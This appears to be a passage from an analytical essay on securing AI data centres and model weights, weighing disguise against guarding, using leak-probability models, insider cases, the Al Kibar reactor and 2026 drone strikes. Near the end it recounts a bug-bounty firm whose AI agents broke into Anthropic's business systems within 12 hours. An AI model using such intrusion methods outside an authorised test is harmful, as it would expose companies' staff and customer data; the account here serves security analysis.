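A leak usually weakens a guarded site without leaving it open. Suppose a site has four independent layers of defence, and each stops nine attacks in ten, so one attack in 10,000 gets through. If a guard sells the way past one layer, one attack in 1,000 gets through, which is still rare. Now suppose another owner relies on a disguise that only one attacker in 10,000 would see through. If an employee tells an attacker the address, that attacker is certain to find the system, and only an ordinary lock on the door is left to stop him.

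The owner may not notice a leak, because a conversation usually leaves no trace. A secret with a 5 percent chance of leaking each year has about a 40 percent chance of leaking within ten years. Whether or not it leaks, the owner could see no sign of trouble in that time and might decide to spend less on locks.

### How quickly a secret leaks

The risk depends on how many people know the secret and for how long. If each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of giving it away in a year, by accident or on purpose, then over *t* years

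**chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)**

Ten people who keep a secret for three years have 30 person-years in which to let it slip.

Estimating *p* is the hard part. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated it from three scandals to test whether something like a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. For each scandal, he took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years before it came out. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by then.

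- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, involved up to 30,000 people and lasted six years. That gives a *p* of about 4 in a million.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from men with syphilis. With 6,700 people and 25 years, *p* is almost the same.
- The FBI's laboratory used unreliable forensic methods. With 500 people and six years, *p* is 245 in a million, about 60 times higher.

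Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, builds on a critique by the philosopher M Dentith and finds several faults with these figures. Grimes could sample only secrets that came out, which probably makes his *p* too high. But he also counted whole institutions as insiders, when most of their staff may have known nothing, which makes his *p* too low. The cases also differ greatly. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals.

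Grimes acknowledges the first two problems and thinks the second is larger. He notes that in the FBI case, for example, only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If they were the only people who knew, *p* rises to about 0.4 percent.

The table gives the chance of exposure over three years at Grimes's lowest and highest values, and at this still higher one.

| Chance that one person leaks in a year | 10 people know | 300 people know | 3,000 people know |
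|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.01% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.0245% (FBI, 500 people) | 0.7% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.4% (FBI, 28 people) | 11% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Grimes's own formula gives slightly lower results for large groups because it caps expected leaks at one a year. For 3,000 people at the middle rate, it gives 79 percent instead of 89.

Ten people might be enough to install and run a disguised server in an office. A small data centre could easily involve 300, including builders, electricians, suppliers and staff. A campus takes thousands. Roughly 3,000 people were working on the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and the number has since been as high as 9,000, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, written for Oracle (Souders, 2026). Abilene's location is public, so those workers have no secret to keep, but a hidden campus of that size would need a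 similar workforce.

In the earlier example of a system worth $1 billion, disguise was better than open guarding only if the chance of discovery stayed below 6.25 percent. If leaks were the only danger, about 5,300 people could know the secret for three years at the lowest leak rate, 87 at the middle rate and five at the highest. This range is too wide for an owner to work out from the model how many people are safe to trust, so the model is more useful as a reason to tell as few people as possible.

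Staff turnover adds to the risk, because builders who leave still know the address. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the original paper's curves for shrinking groups showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. The flaw did not affect the results for groups of constant size. Grimes agreed, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restates the model so that the risk accumulates as the group changes. An owner can account for turnover by adding up person-years, including those of former staff.

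Secrecy protects a hidden server less well than it protected Grimes's scandals, for two further reasons. His figures measure how long it took the public to find out, but a foreign intelligence service could have learned about PRISM years before the newspapers did. An attacker also needs less proof than the public does. Hagen points out that leaks often fail to expose a conspiracy because people treat them as rumours, but a thief who hears a rumour about a server can check whether it is true.

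The model also assumes that people leak at random. An attacker with money will look for the employee who has debts or a grievance, so a state that is recruiting insiders may raise *p* well above the historical figures. The owner can respond by telling each person only part of the secret. An electrician who has to know that a room uses a lot of power can do the job without knowing whose AI is running there.

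### Amazon's list of addresses

Amazon used false names to limit what outsiders knew about its data centres. According to WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018), the company often rented space in other companies' buildings or operated through little-known subsidiaries such as VaData. At one site, Amazon's badges and its letters to the building manager carried the name "Vandalay Industries".

On 11 October 2018, WikiLeaks published a confidential Amazon document from late 2015. It gave the addresses of more than 100 data centres in 15 cities and nine countries, and some details of how they operated. DCD, the trade publication that had called Amazon's policy "bogus secrecy" two years earlier, reported that the document listed 38 facilities in Northern Virginia. Amazon declined to comment. WikiLeaks also produced a map of the sites and a puzzle game that encouraged people to research them.

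A leaked list of addresses exposes every building on it at once. Companies need such lists to pay bills, send technicians and arrange insurance, so even an owner who hides a model among 100 ordinary offices probably has a file that names all 100. A leak does less damage if the file doesn't say which office holds the model. The owner can keep that fact separate and share it with far fewer people.

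Amazon's document was almost three years old when it leaked, but its age hardly reduced its value to an attacker, because most of the building locations would still have been correct. An intruder would still have had to get past the buildings' access controls.

### Insiders at AI companies

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the company found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer had no authority to use the room and had used a workplace software tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars.

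Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on a detained former OpenAI engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

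Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that prosecutors also told the court they know of no evidence that he engaged in espionage or acted for a foreign government. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, and nobody has suggested that he was looking for a hidden server. But if the prosecutors' account is right, somebody recorded OpenAI's meetings for weeks before the company noticed. Recordings like these could easily include the location of a secret site.

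In an earlier case involving documents, a grand jury indicted a Google engineer in 2024 on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets. He allegedly stole them while secretly working for two companies based in China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often employees of AI companies leak secrets, and the public hears only about people who get caught. But a company that protects its weights with two-person approval and limits on outgoing data has no comparable way to stop an employee from mentioning an address to a friend.

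### The Syrian reactor at Al Kibar

A state can combine insiders with satellites and intercepted messages, and it can keep looking for years. Syria faced all of this when it tried to hide a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert. Much of the public account comes from *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which American intelligence officials explained how they had identified the reactor.

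Syria probably began building the reactor in 2001, with North Korean help, near Al Kibar on the Euphrates. It closely resembled a reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea, which has a distinctive outline. Once the main hall was complete, the Syrians added thin outer walls and a light roof that turned the building into a plain box. It stood in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor.

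The Syrians also hid the equipment that usually reveals a reactor. No power lines, large ventilation systems or cooling towers were visible. Pipes brought river water to an underground tank, and another pipeline would return the heated water to the river. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) quotes David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, who wrote that the engineers went to "astonishing lengths" to hide these features.

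Syria was preparing to get rid of about as much heat as a 25-megawatt data centre produces, without any cooling equipment that satellites could recognise. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear security, puts the heat output of the Yongbyon reactor at 25 megawatts, and US officials judged the Syrian reactor to be about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection of data centres becomes reliable at less than half that size. A data centre would be harder to hide than the reactor, though, because it needs a power supply as well as cooling. The New Carlisle campus also produces about 40 times as much heat as the Syrian reactor would have.

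#### No fence and no missiles

Syria also avoided visible defences at Al Kibar. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) notes that the site had no security fence or other protection around it. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) adds that no surface-to-air missiles were nearby, and treats their absence as part of the deception.

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, later cited this lack of defences as evidence of innocence. "Is it logical for a nuclear site to be left without protection", he asked in an interview reported by the Associated Press (2008). He said the building was an unused military facility. Governments normally do protect nuclear sites, which gives his argument some force but also explains why leaving out the defences made the disguise more convincing.

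#### How the disguise failed

From 2001 the United States received information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. By 2003 its analysts thought the work was probably nuclear, because of who was involved, but they did not know where it was happening. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large, unidentified building.

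Ogle Earth (2008), a blog about satellite imagery, reports from Albright and Brannan's study that the building's purpose remained a mystery even after it was found, until Israel gave the CIA new evidence in 2007. That spring, US officials obtained dozens of photographs taken at ground level, including some from inside the building during construction. The photographs showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the tubes for its control rods.

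Analysts then checked that the photographs showed the right building. They matched its windows, doors and other openings to the satellite images. In one case they traced a duct from a crawlspace to the window where it came out. Someone had taken photographs inside the building, but the officials refused to say where the photographs came from, so it is unclear whether an insider handed them over or somebody stole them.

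Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. US officials thought it was weeks or perhaps months from ready to operate. Syria demolished the remains on 10 October, buried them and put up a new building on the site. The demolition exposed heavy concrete structures inside, which gave analysts further evidence that it had been a reactor.

The United States and Israel both had reasons to want people to believe this account. According to NTI, some experts were sceptical at first, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. US officials had low confidence that Syria meant it for a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium, although they could see no other reason to build it.

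#### Choosing between disguise and visible defences

Missile batteries around the anonymous desert building at Al Kibar would have made analysts wonder what was inside. Syria left them out, which kept the building's purpose secret for about six years but meant nothing at the site could stop the aircraft once the secret was discovered.

An AI owner who worries only about theft can avoid most of this conflict by relying on invisible defences such as encryption. Defences against bombing are much harder to hide. An owner can bury a building or reinforce its roof, but satellites may record the work, and missile batteries have to stand in the open. The owner of a disguised AI site that has to survive an air strike would therefore face much the same choice as Syria did.

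The way the United States found the reactor also suggests how a state might search for a secret AI project. It could track well-known researchers and large orders of processors, then look for unexplained buildings where they end up. Disguising the building with a plain roof would not help much against the tracking.

### Iran's video of Stargate UAE

On 3 April 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video threatening the Stargate UAE data centre, which OpenAI and its partners were building near Abu Dhabi. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026), the video zooms in on Google Maps to what looks like empty desert, with the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." It then switches to a night-vision view of the same area that shows the whole campus.

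OpenAI had publicly announced the project, and anyone could have learned roughly where the campus was, so the video does not prove that Iran found a hidden site. Journalists already knew many of the details. TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the campus covers about 19 square kilometres, has a planned capacity of one gigawatt and is expected to cost more than $30 billion.

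The video also does not show that Google concealed the site. Online maps often use old images, so the picture of empty desert may date from before construction. TNW describes this part of the video as blurred rather than empty, and neither article explains why the campus did not appear.

The video shows that Iran had a more recent image of the campus and wanted the companies to know it was a possible target. TNW says it was the first time the Guard had threatened a specific data centre by name. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in four countries. Iran had already attacked Amazon's data centres in the region, so the threat was credible, though Iran had not carried it out by 6 April. An owner would be unwise to rely on an out-of-date map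 for protection, but the case does not show whether a serious disguise would work, because nobody had tried to disguise the campus.

### What disguise can still do against a state

Defenders of disguise can accept that a determined state will probably find a hidden site eventually. They reply that the delay is valuable in itself, that searching costs the state money, and that the disguise still works against all weaker adversaries.

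Al Kibar supports the argument about delay. The United States had some of the world's best satellites and suspected nuclear cooperation years before it found the building. After finding it, analysts still needed a year or more, and photographs from inside, to recognise what it was. Albright and Brannan called the case "a sobering reminder" of how hard it is to identify secret nuclear work.

Delay is most useful when the secret has an end date. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. At the middle rate in the table, the chance of a leak is under 4 percent if 300 people know about an AI training run that lasts six months, but 52 percent if the same number know about a hidden data centre for ten years. Syria's reactor had to stay hidden until it was running, but the secrecy failed weeks or months too early.

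A permanent site gains less from delaying discovery. If a state takes four years to find a hidden data centre, the original model may be obsolete by then, but the owner will probably have installed a newer one that the state can steal instead.

How well a high search cost protects a hidden system depends on the state's budget and its other ways of finding the system. In the earlier example of a server hidden in one of 1,000 offices, the search cost $10 million on average. That is the entire budget of a standard state operation on RAND's scale (OC4), which would leave nothing for the theft. For a top-priority operation (OC5) with a budget of $1 billion, it is only 1 percent. But if an employee will sell the address for $500,000, either kind of operation can skip the search. The disguise can't cost the attacker more than the price of the cheapest informant, so it makes sense to give the few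 people who know the address good pay and good treatment.

Smuggling cases give some idea of how well disguise works against investigators. US prosecutors have brought several cases over AI servers with false labels. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes related charges against four people accused of conspiring to export Nvidia processors illegally to China. Prosecutions cover only the shipments that somebody discovered, so we can't tell from them how many got through.

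The claim that disguise stops weaker attackers is the most convincing of the three, as long as a state that discovers the site keeps it secret. Opportunists and most criminal groups could not have intercepted messages between Syria and North Korea or obtained photographs from inside the Al Kibar reactor. But they can read a published list, and WikiLeaks gave everyone Amazon's addresses at once. US officials also showed reporters the Al Kibar photographs seven months after the bombing.

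Syria may also have given up less than it seems by leaving Al Kibar undefended. If its leaders believed their missiles would not stop Israeli aircraft, they would have expected visible defences to attract attention without saving the reactor. Disguise would then have been a reasonable gamble, and it nearly worked.

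## Does guarding survive a state attacker?

A state that knows where a guarded site is can destroy the building or steal what is inside. Two wars in 2026 produced plenty of evidence about destruction. There is much less evidence about theft, which owners may never notice.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres on 1 March 2026, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and striking near a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported structural damage, interrupted power and some water damage from fighting the fires (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive. People in Dubai and Abu Dhabi woke up unable to pay for taxis, order food or use their banking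 apps (Jain, *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*, 2026).

AWS's plans covered the loss of a building but not a war. It divides each region into *availability zones*, groups of one or more data centres, so that customers who use several zones can keep running if one fails. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones.

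Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed, and that most had recovered elsewhere before the second failed. Only data that nobody had copied out in time was permanently lost.

Amazon also gave customers credits for March worth an estimated $150 million, according to Forbes Croatia's *Nakon vojnih ciljeva, oni su sljedeći na meti*. The same article quotes an insurance broker who says nearly all data centre policies exclude war. If a state bombs a data centre, the owner will therefore usually have to pay for the damage.

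### Three Yandex data centres in four days

In October Ukraine attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centres since September, and President Zelensky called the attacks on Yandex a response in kind. Drones shut down two of the company's five data centres, at Sasovo on 8 October and Vladimir on 11 October, and disabled part of a third at Kaluga on 9 October, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), a Reuters report.

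UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems, who said the company could cope with losing one site, would have serious problems after losing two, and might lose core services after losing three. The third strike alone disrupted more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, and the failures spread to banks and shops that rented space in Yandex's cloud. Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services by 29 October, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. But an industry source quoted in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* said replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

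Sasovo and Vladimir also held the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published on 16 October, predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI, because Russia cannot easily replace the machines' American chips. Yandex later said all three had survived and it was moving them to new sites, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

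The permanent loss was mainly customers' data. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of the affected data in its cloud, and that the other 2.84 percent is gone. Customers who had turned on its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex's file-storage service keeps copies of each file at different sites. By 30 November, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of that service's data and had not confirmed any case where every copy of a file was lost, Vedomosti reports.

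A backup protects data only if the same attack can't reach it. The head of a dating app with 8,000 users told Reuters that his company couldn't access its backup database because it was also in Yandex's cloud.

### What the strikes can show

These were large buildings at known addresses with little protection from the air. One expert quoted by UA.News blamed the damage to Yandex on the company building its data centres in peacetime without considering such threats. The Kremlin had warned Russian operators to prepare for drone attacks, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). But most of the protective measures described below came after the strikes. The cases therefore show that a state can cheaply put an ordinary data centre out of action, but not how a site with a reinforced roof and its own air defences would fare.

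Not every strike caused an outage. Drones hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October, and one belonging to the internet company VK four days later. Both companies said their services kept running. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Sberbank site was still under construction, which would explain why the strike didn't interrupt the bank's services.

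Disguise would not have been a realistic alternative for Yandex. The Vladimir site has a capacity of 40 to 50 megawatts, four or five times the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a data centre. After the strikes, Yandex removed its data centres in four regions from its online maps, but this can't have hidden much because the attacker had already bombed three of them.

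Yandex is also keeping the new locations of its supercomputers secret, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. This secrecy is more useful because Ukraine does not already know where they are. An owner can sometimes move the most valuable equipment in a campus, even though the campus itself has to stay where it is. Yandex's machines ranked between 101st and 161st in the world in June 2026, so they are small enough to take apart and set up somewhere else.

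### The price of surviving an air attack

The most thorough protection is to build underground. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes a bunker salesman who puts the cost of a nuclear-hardened data centre in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground. A hardened data centre of average size, 100,000 square feet, would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and computers, and would take more than three years to build, instead of one and a half to three.

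The price of a bunker matters less for AI than for ordinary computing, because AI machines are so expensive for their size. The small data centre in the earlier examples has 3,200 processors in 400 servers. At half a million dollars per server, its computers cost $200 million. If they fit into 10,000 square feet, a bunker would add about $10 million, or 5 percent of the price of the computers. The delay is probably a bigger obstacle for a company that wants its new chips running as soon as possible.

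A bunker also leaves the cooling units and the power substation exposed on the surface. Drones that destroy this equipment can stop the computers without touching them, so a bunker is better at preserving the machines and the weights than at keeping the service running. A Russian industry executive quoted by the newspaper Kommersant said that earth would probably stop light drones, but heavier explosive charges might break through it.

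A cheaper approach is to reinforce a building on the surface. In July 2026, before the Yandex strikes, the Russian insurance company VSK invited offers for a data centre that could withstand a drone. CNews obtained the specification, which describes a drone weighing up to 350 kilograms, flying at up to 350 kilometres an hour and carrying the equivalent of 80 kilograms of TNT. Ventilation shafts must have bends so that a drone or fragments can't fly straight in. Steel mesh over the generators and cooling units is supposed to catch the drone and make it explode at a safe distance.

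After the October strikes, the Russian government sent operators its own requirements. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* lists camouflage, nets, jammers and underground construction among the measures. An investment director told Kommersant that adding 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost could not be compared with losing 87 percent of its value. But spending 10 percent to avoid an 87 percent loss is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 11.5 percentage points over the life of the site. In October drones struck five of Russia's roughly 250 data centres, or 2 percent. If attacks continued at that rate and the protection always worked, the measures would pay for themselves in about six months. The same spending would be hard to justify in Indiana, where the risk of attack is much lower.

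#### Who would shoot down the drones

Owners can buy some air defences themselves. The Russian electricity network company Rosseti set aside 604.63 million roubles in 2025 for anti-drone systems at 14 substations around Moscow, according to CNews' *Российский энергогигант потратит сотни миллионов на защиту 14 объектов от БПЛА* (2025). That is about 43 million roubles per substation, or roughly half a million dollars at the time. But these systems are designed for small civilian drones, which are much lighter than the one in VSK's specification.

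Stopping military drones is mostly a job for governments. In the United States, private operators may not destroy drones, according to Forbes Croatia. Aviation law in most places also forbids them to jam a drone's signals without permission, and some newer drones send no control signals to jam, according to a Scientific American article by Chris Stokel-Walker that Interfax-Ukraine translated. In Russia, the executive quoted by Kommersant doubted that the army could quickly protect 250 data centres.

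Even good air defences can fail against a large attack. If they stop 95 percent of drones and the attacker sends 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 479 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Vladimir strike. However, letting one drone through can be less damaging than letting one thief through, because a drone may wreck only part of a large site, as at Kaluga, while a thief can take the whole model.

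Distance also helps protect data centres. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that those inside the United States or China are fairly safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, another US think tank, consider military strikes on American data centres a serious and imminent threat, according to the property news site Bisnow, partly because advances in drones allow attacks far from any front line.

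### The new plan for Stargate UAE

The Emirati government has apparently decided that guarding one large site is not enough. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a review of the 5-gigawatt project that includes Stargate UAE. The project was originally planned as a single campus of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but four of Reuters' six sources said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

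Officials are considering putting some of these underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. Builders are expected to finish the first phase on the original site, with some extra protection.

All the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not find out how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

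Two of the sources also confirmed that Iran's April video showed the right site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, and Reuters says its location had not been public, which makes it somewhat more likely that Iran found it through its own intelligence. If the owners relied at all on keeping the exact address secret, that protection ended less than a year after construction began.

### How well AI companies could resist theft by a state

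A state that wants a rival's AI model would usually gain more by copying it than by bombing it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on a security blog, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's security scale, which is too low to stop a state. ProtoThema's assessment was similar or slightly lower. Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4. It allows only approved programs to run on certain systems. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces that limit at the network level, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

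Companies say much the same about themselves. Under its ASL-3 security standard, which it says it has put in place, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers who want the weights. But as *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out, the policy excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider. This exclusion matters because a leading model is the kind of target a state would single out.

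The same essay that puts companies at SL3 lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, none of which required the resources of a state. In March, a badly configured system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before its planned announcement, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code program. In April, unauthorised users reached the model itself through a contractor's access.

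#### Theft and sabotage at US data centres

A 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI judged every leading US AI data centre vulnerable to Chinese spies. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote it, spent a year on the research and visited one data centre with former members of US special forces. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that the Harrises learned of from officials and operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a large technology company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers tried to disable a component whose loss would have shut down the whole site for months.

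By one published estimate, a sabotage attack costing about $20,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, the closure would waste 10 to 20 percent of that life, worth $200 million to $400 million. On RAND's scale, $20,000 is only twice the budget of a professional opportunist, so the attacker would not need to be a state. The published version leaves out how the attack works, so the estimate cannot be checked.

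Repairs could be slow because China makes many of the critical parts, and some have waiting lists of several years. The authors think China might delay deliveries further if it believed the United States was close to an AI breakthrough.

They also spoke to a former OpenAI researcher who described two ways to steal the company's weights. Somebody had reported one of them on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Edouard Harris warned that owners might be unable to upgrade security at dozens of sites enough to use them for their most important models.

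#### What SL5 would require

The draft SL5 standard concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare, because owners cannot add them in a hurry. Its sponsors want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues set out the main parts:

- A network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights stay in separate *weight enclaves*, where only approved and signed programs can run.
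- Rooms built to the US government's rules for secret intelligence work, with double doors that let people through one at a time and shielding against electronic eavesdropping.
- Two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.
- Close vetting and monitoring of staff, with at least two people present in the most sensitive areas.

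Some of this is not yet possible with ordinary commercial products. The chips' makers do not promise protection against physical attacks, and better chips take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Nevo, who led RAND's original study, has proposed a national programme to work on hardware, software, staff and buildings together.

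RAND's newer SL5 design avoids some of these problems, but only for sites that run finished models. The company would still need to protect the weights during training, when researchers keep changing the programs that use them.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In early October 2026 Cathedral, a startup a few months old, told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. Former members of DOGE, the short-lived US government cost-cutting body, founded the startup, which does cybersecurity work for the government.

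Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to get in through sales and office software made by other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, information about salaries and job offers, and internal messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the original Washington Post story.

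Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral did not get model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

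Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed accepted practice and looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

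The case offers some support for guarding. The agents got through the outer defences but not to the weights, which is how separate layers of defence should work. The evidence would be stronger if Cathedral had tried for weeks to reach the weights and failed, but neither side's account describes such an attempt. A state could also have used the access quietly for months, perhaps by reading staff messages to choose whom to recruit.

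The intrusion is a bigger problem for disguise than for guarding. Meeting transcripts and office messages, like the recordings at OpenAI, could reveal the address of a secret site, so an owner who relied on hiding could lose their main defence in the same 12 hours.

### Why extra copies help against bombs and hurt against thieves

Dispersal worked well for some companies caught up in these wars. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, says that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. That helps a web host, whose main danger is usually losing data, but each extra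 copy of a model's weights is another one that an attacker could steal.

Suppose an owner keeps *n* copies of a model at separate sites. Each site has a chance *d* of being destroyed and a chance *s* of being robbed, and the sites are independent. Then

**chance of losing every copy = dⁿ**

**chance that a thief gets at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

The table uses a 20 percent chance of destruction and a 2 percent chance of theft. Losing every copy costs the owner $1 billion. The last two columns show the expected loss if a theft also costs $1 billion, and if it costs $10 billion because a rival state gets the model.

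| Copies | All destroyed | At least one stolen | Expected loss, theft costs $1 billion | Expected loss, theft costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | $220 million | $400 million |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | $80 million | $436 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% | $67 million | $596 million |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.6% | $96 million | $961 million |

An owner who considers theft and destruction equally bad should keep three copies. If theft is ten times worse, one copy is best, even though a bomb would destroy it one time in five.

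Neither risk is independent across sites. One war can reach all the sites in a region, as happened to AWS in Bahrain, so nearby copies add less safety than the table suggests. If every site runs the same software, a thief who could steal the second copy could probably have stolen the first, so the second copy also adds less risk of theft.

#### Backups and running copies

The conflict is much milder for a backup than for a copy in use. Nobody needs to decrypt a backup until a disaster, so an owner can scatter encrypted copies widely and concentrate on protecting the key. The key has to survive too, and copying it brings back the same conflict. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that avoids this by splitting the key into parts. An owner can make five parts, any two of which are enough to rebuild the key, while one alone reveals nothing. If each part faces the same risks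 as a site in the table, the owner loses the key 0.7 percent of the time and a thief gets it 0.4 percent of the time, both lower than for a single copy of the key.

A service needs running copies, so the trade-off remains. Suppose a company needs $2 billion worth of machines to serve its customers and wants to keep going if it loses any one site. If it puts everything in one place, it needs a complete second site for another $2 billion. If it uses five sites worth $500 million each, any four can serve all the customers, so the spare capacity costs only $500 million. But chips at all five sites have to decrypt the weights, which gives a thief five places to try instead of one or two.

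The SL5 draft instead requires each weight enclave to stay inside a single building, and the owner must carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives rather than send them over a network. A company can have several enclaves, but each one needs its own shielded rooms and vetted staff. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across distant sites may be impossible under this rule.

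One compromise is to keep spare machines that hold no weights. They can do less sensitive work until a strike, when the owner sends them an encrypted copy of the weights and releases the key. This gives thieves nothing extra to steal in peacetime, but recovery is quick only if the machines are ready. Yandex's engineers took 13 days to open a new cloud zone after the attacks, and they said this normally takes months.

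Governments are starting to require spare capacity. According to Vedomosti, President Putin signed a decree on 2 November telling commercial data centre operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for approved services. That might cover the loss of one site in ten, but Yandex lost all or part of three out of five sites.

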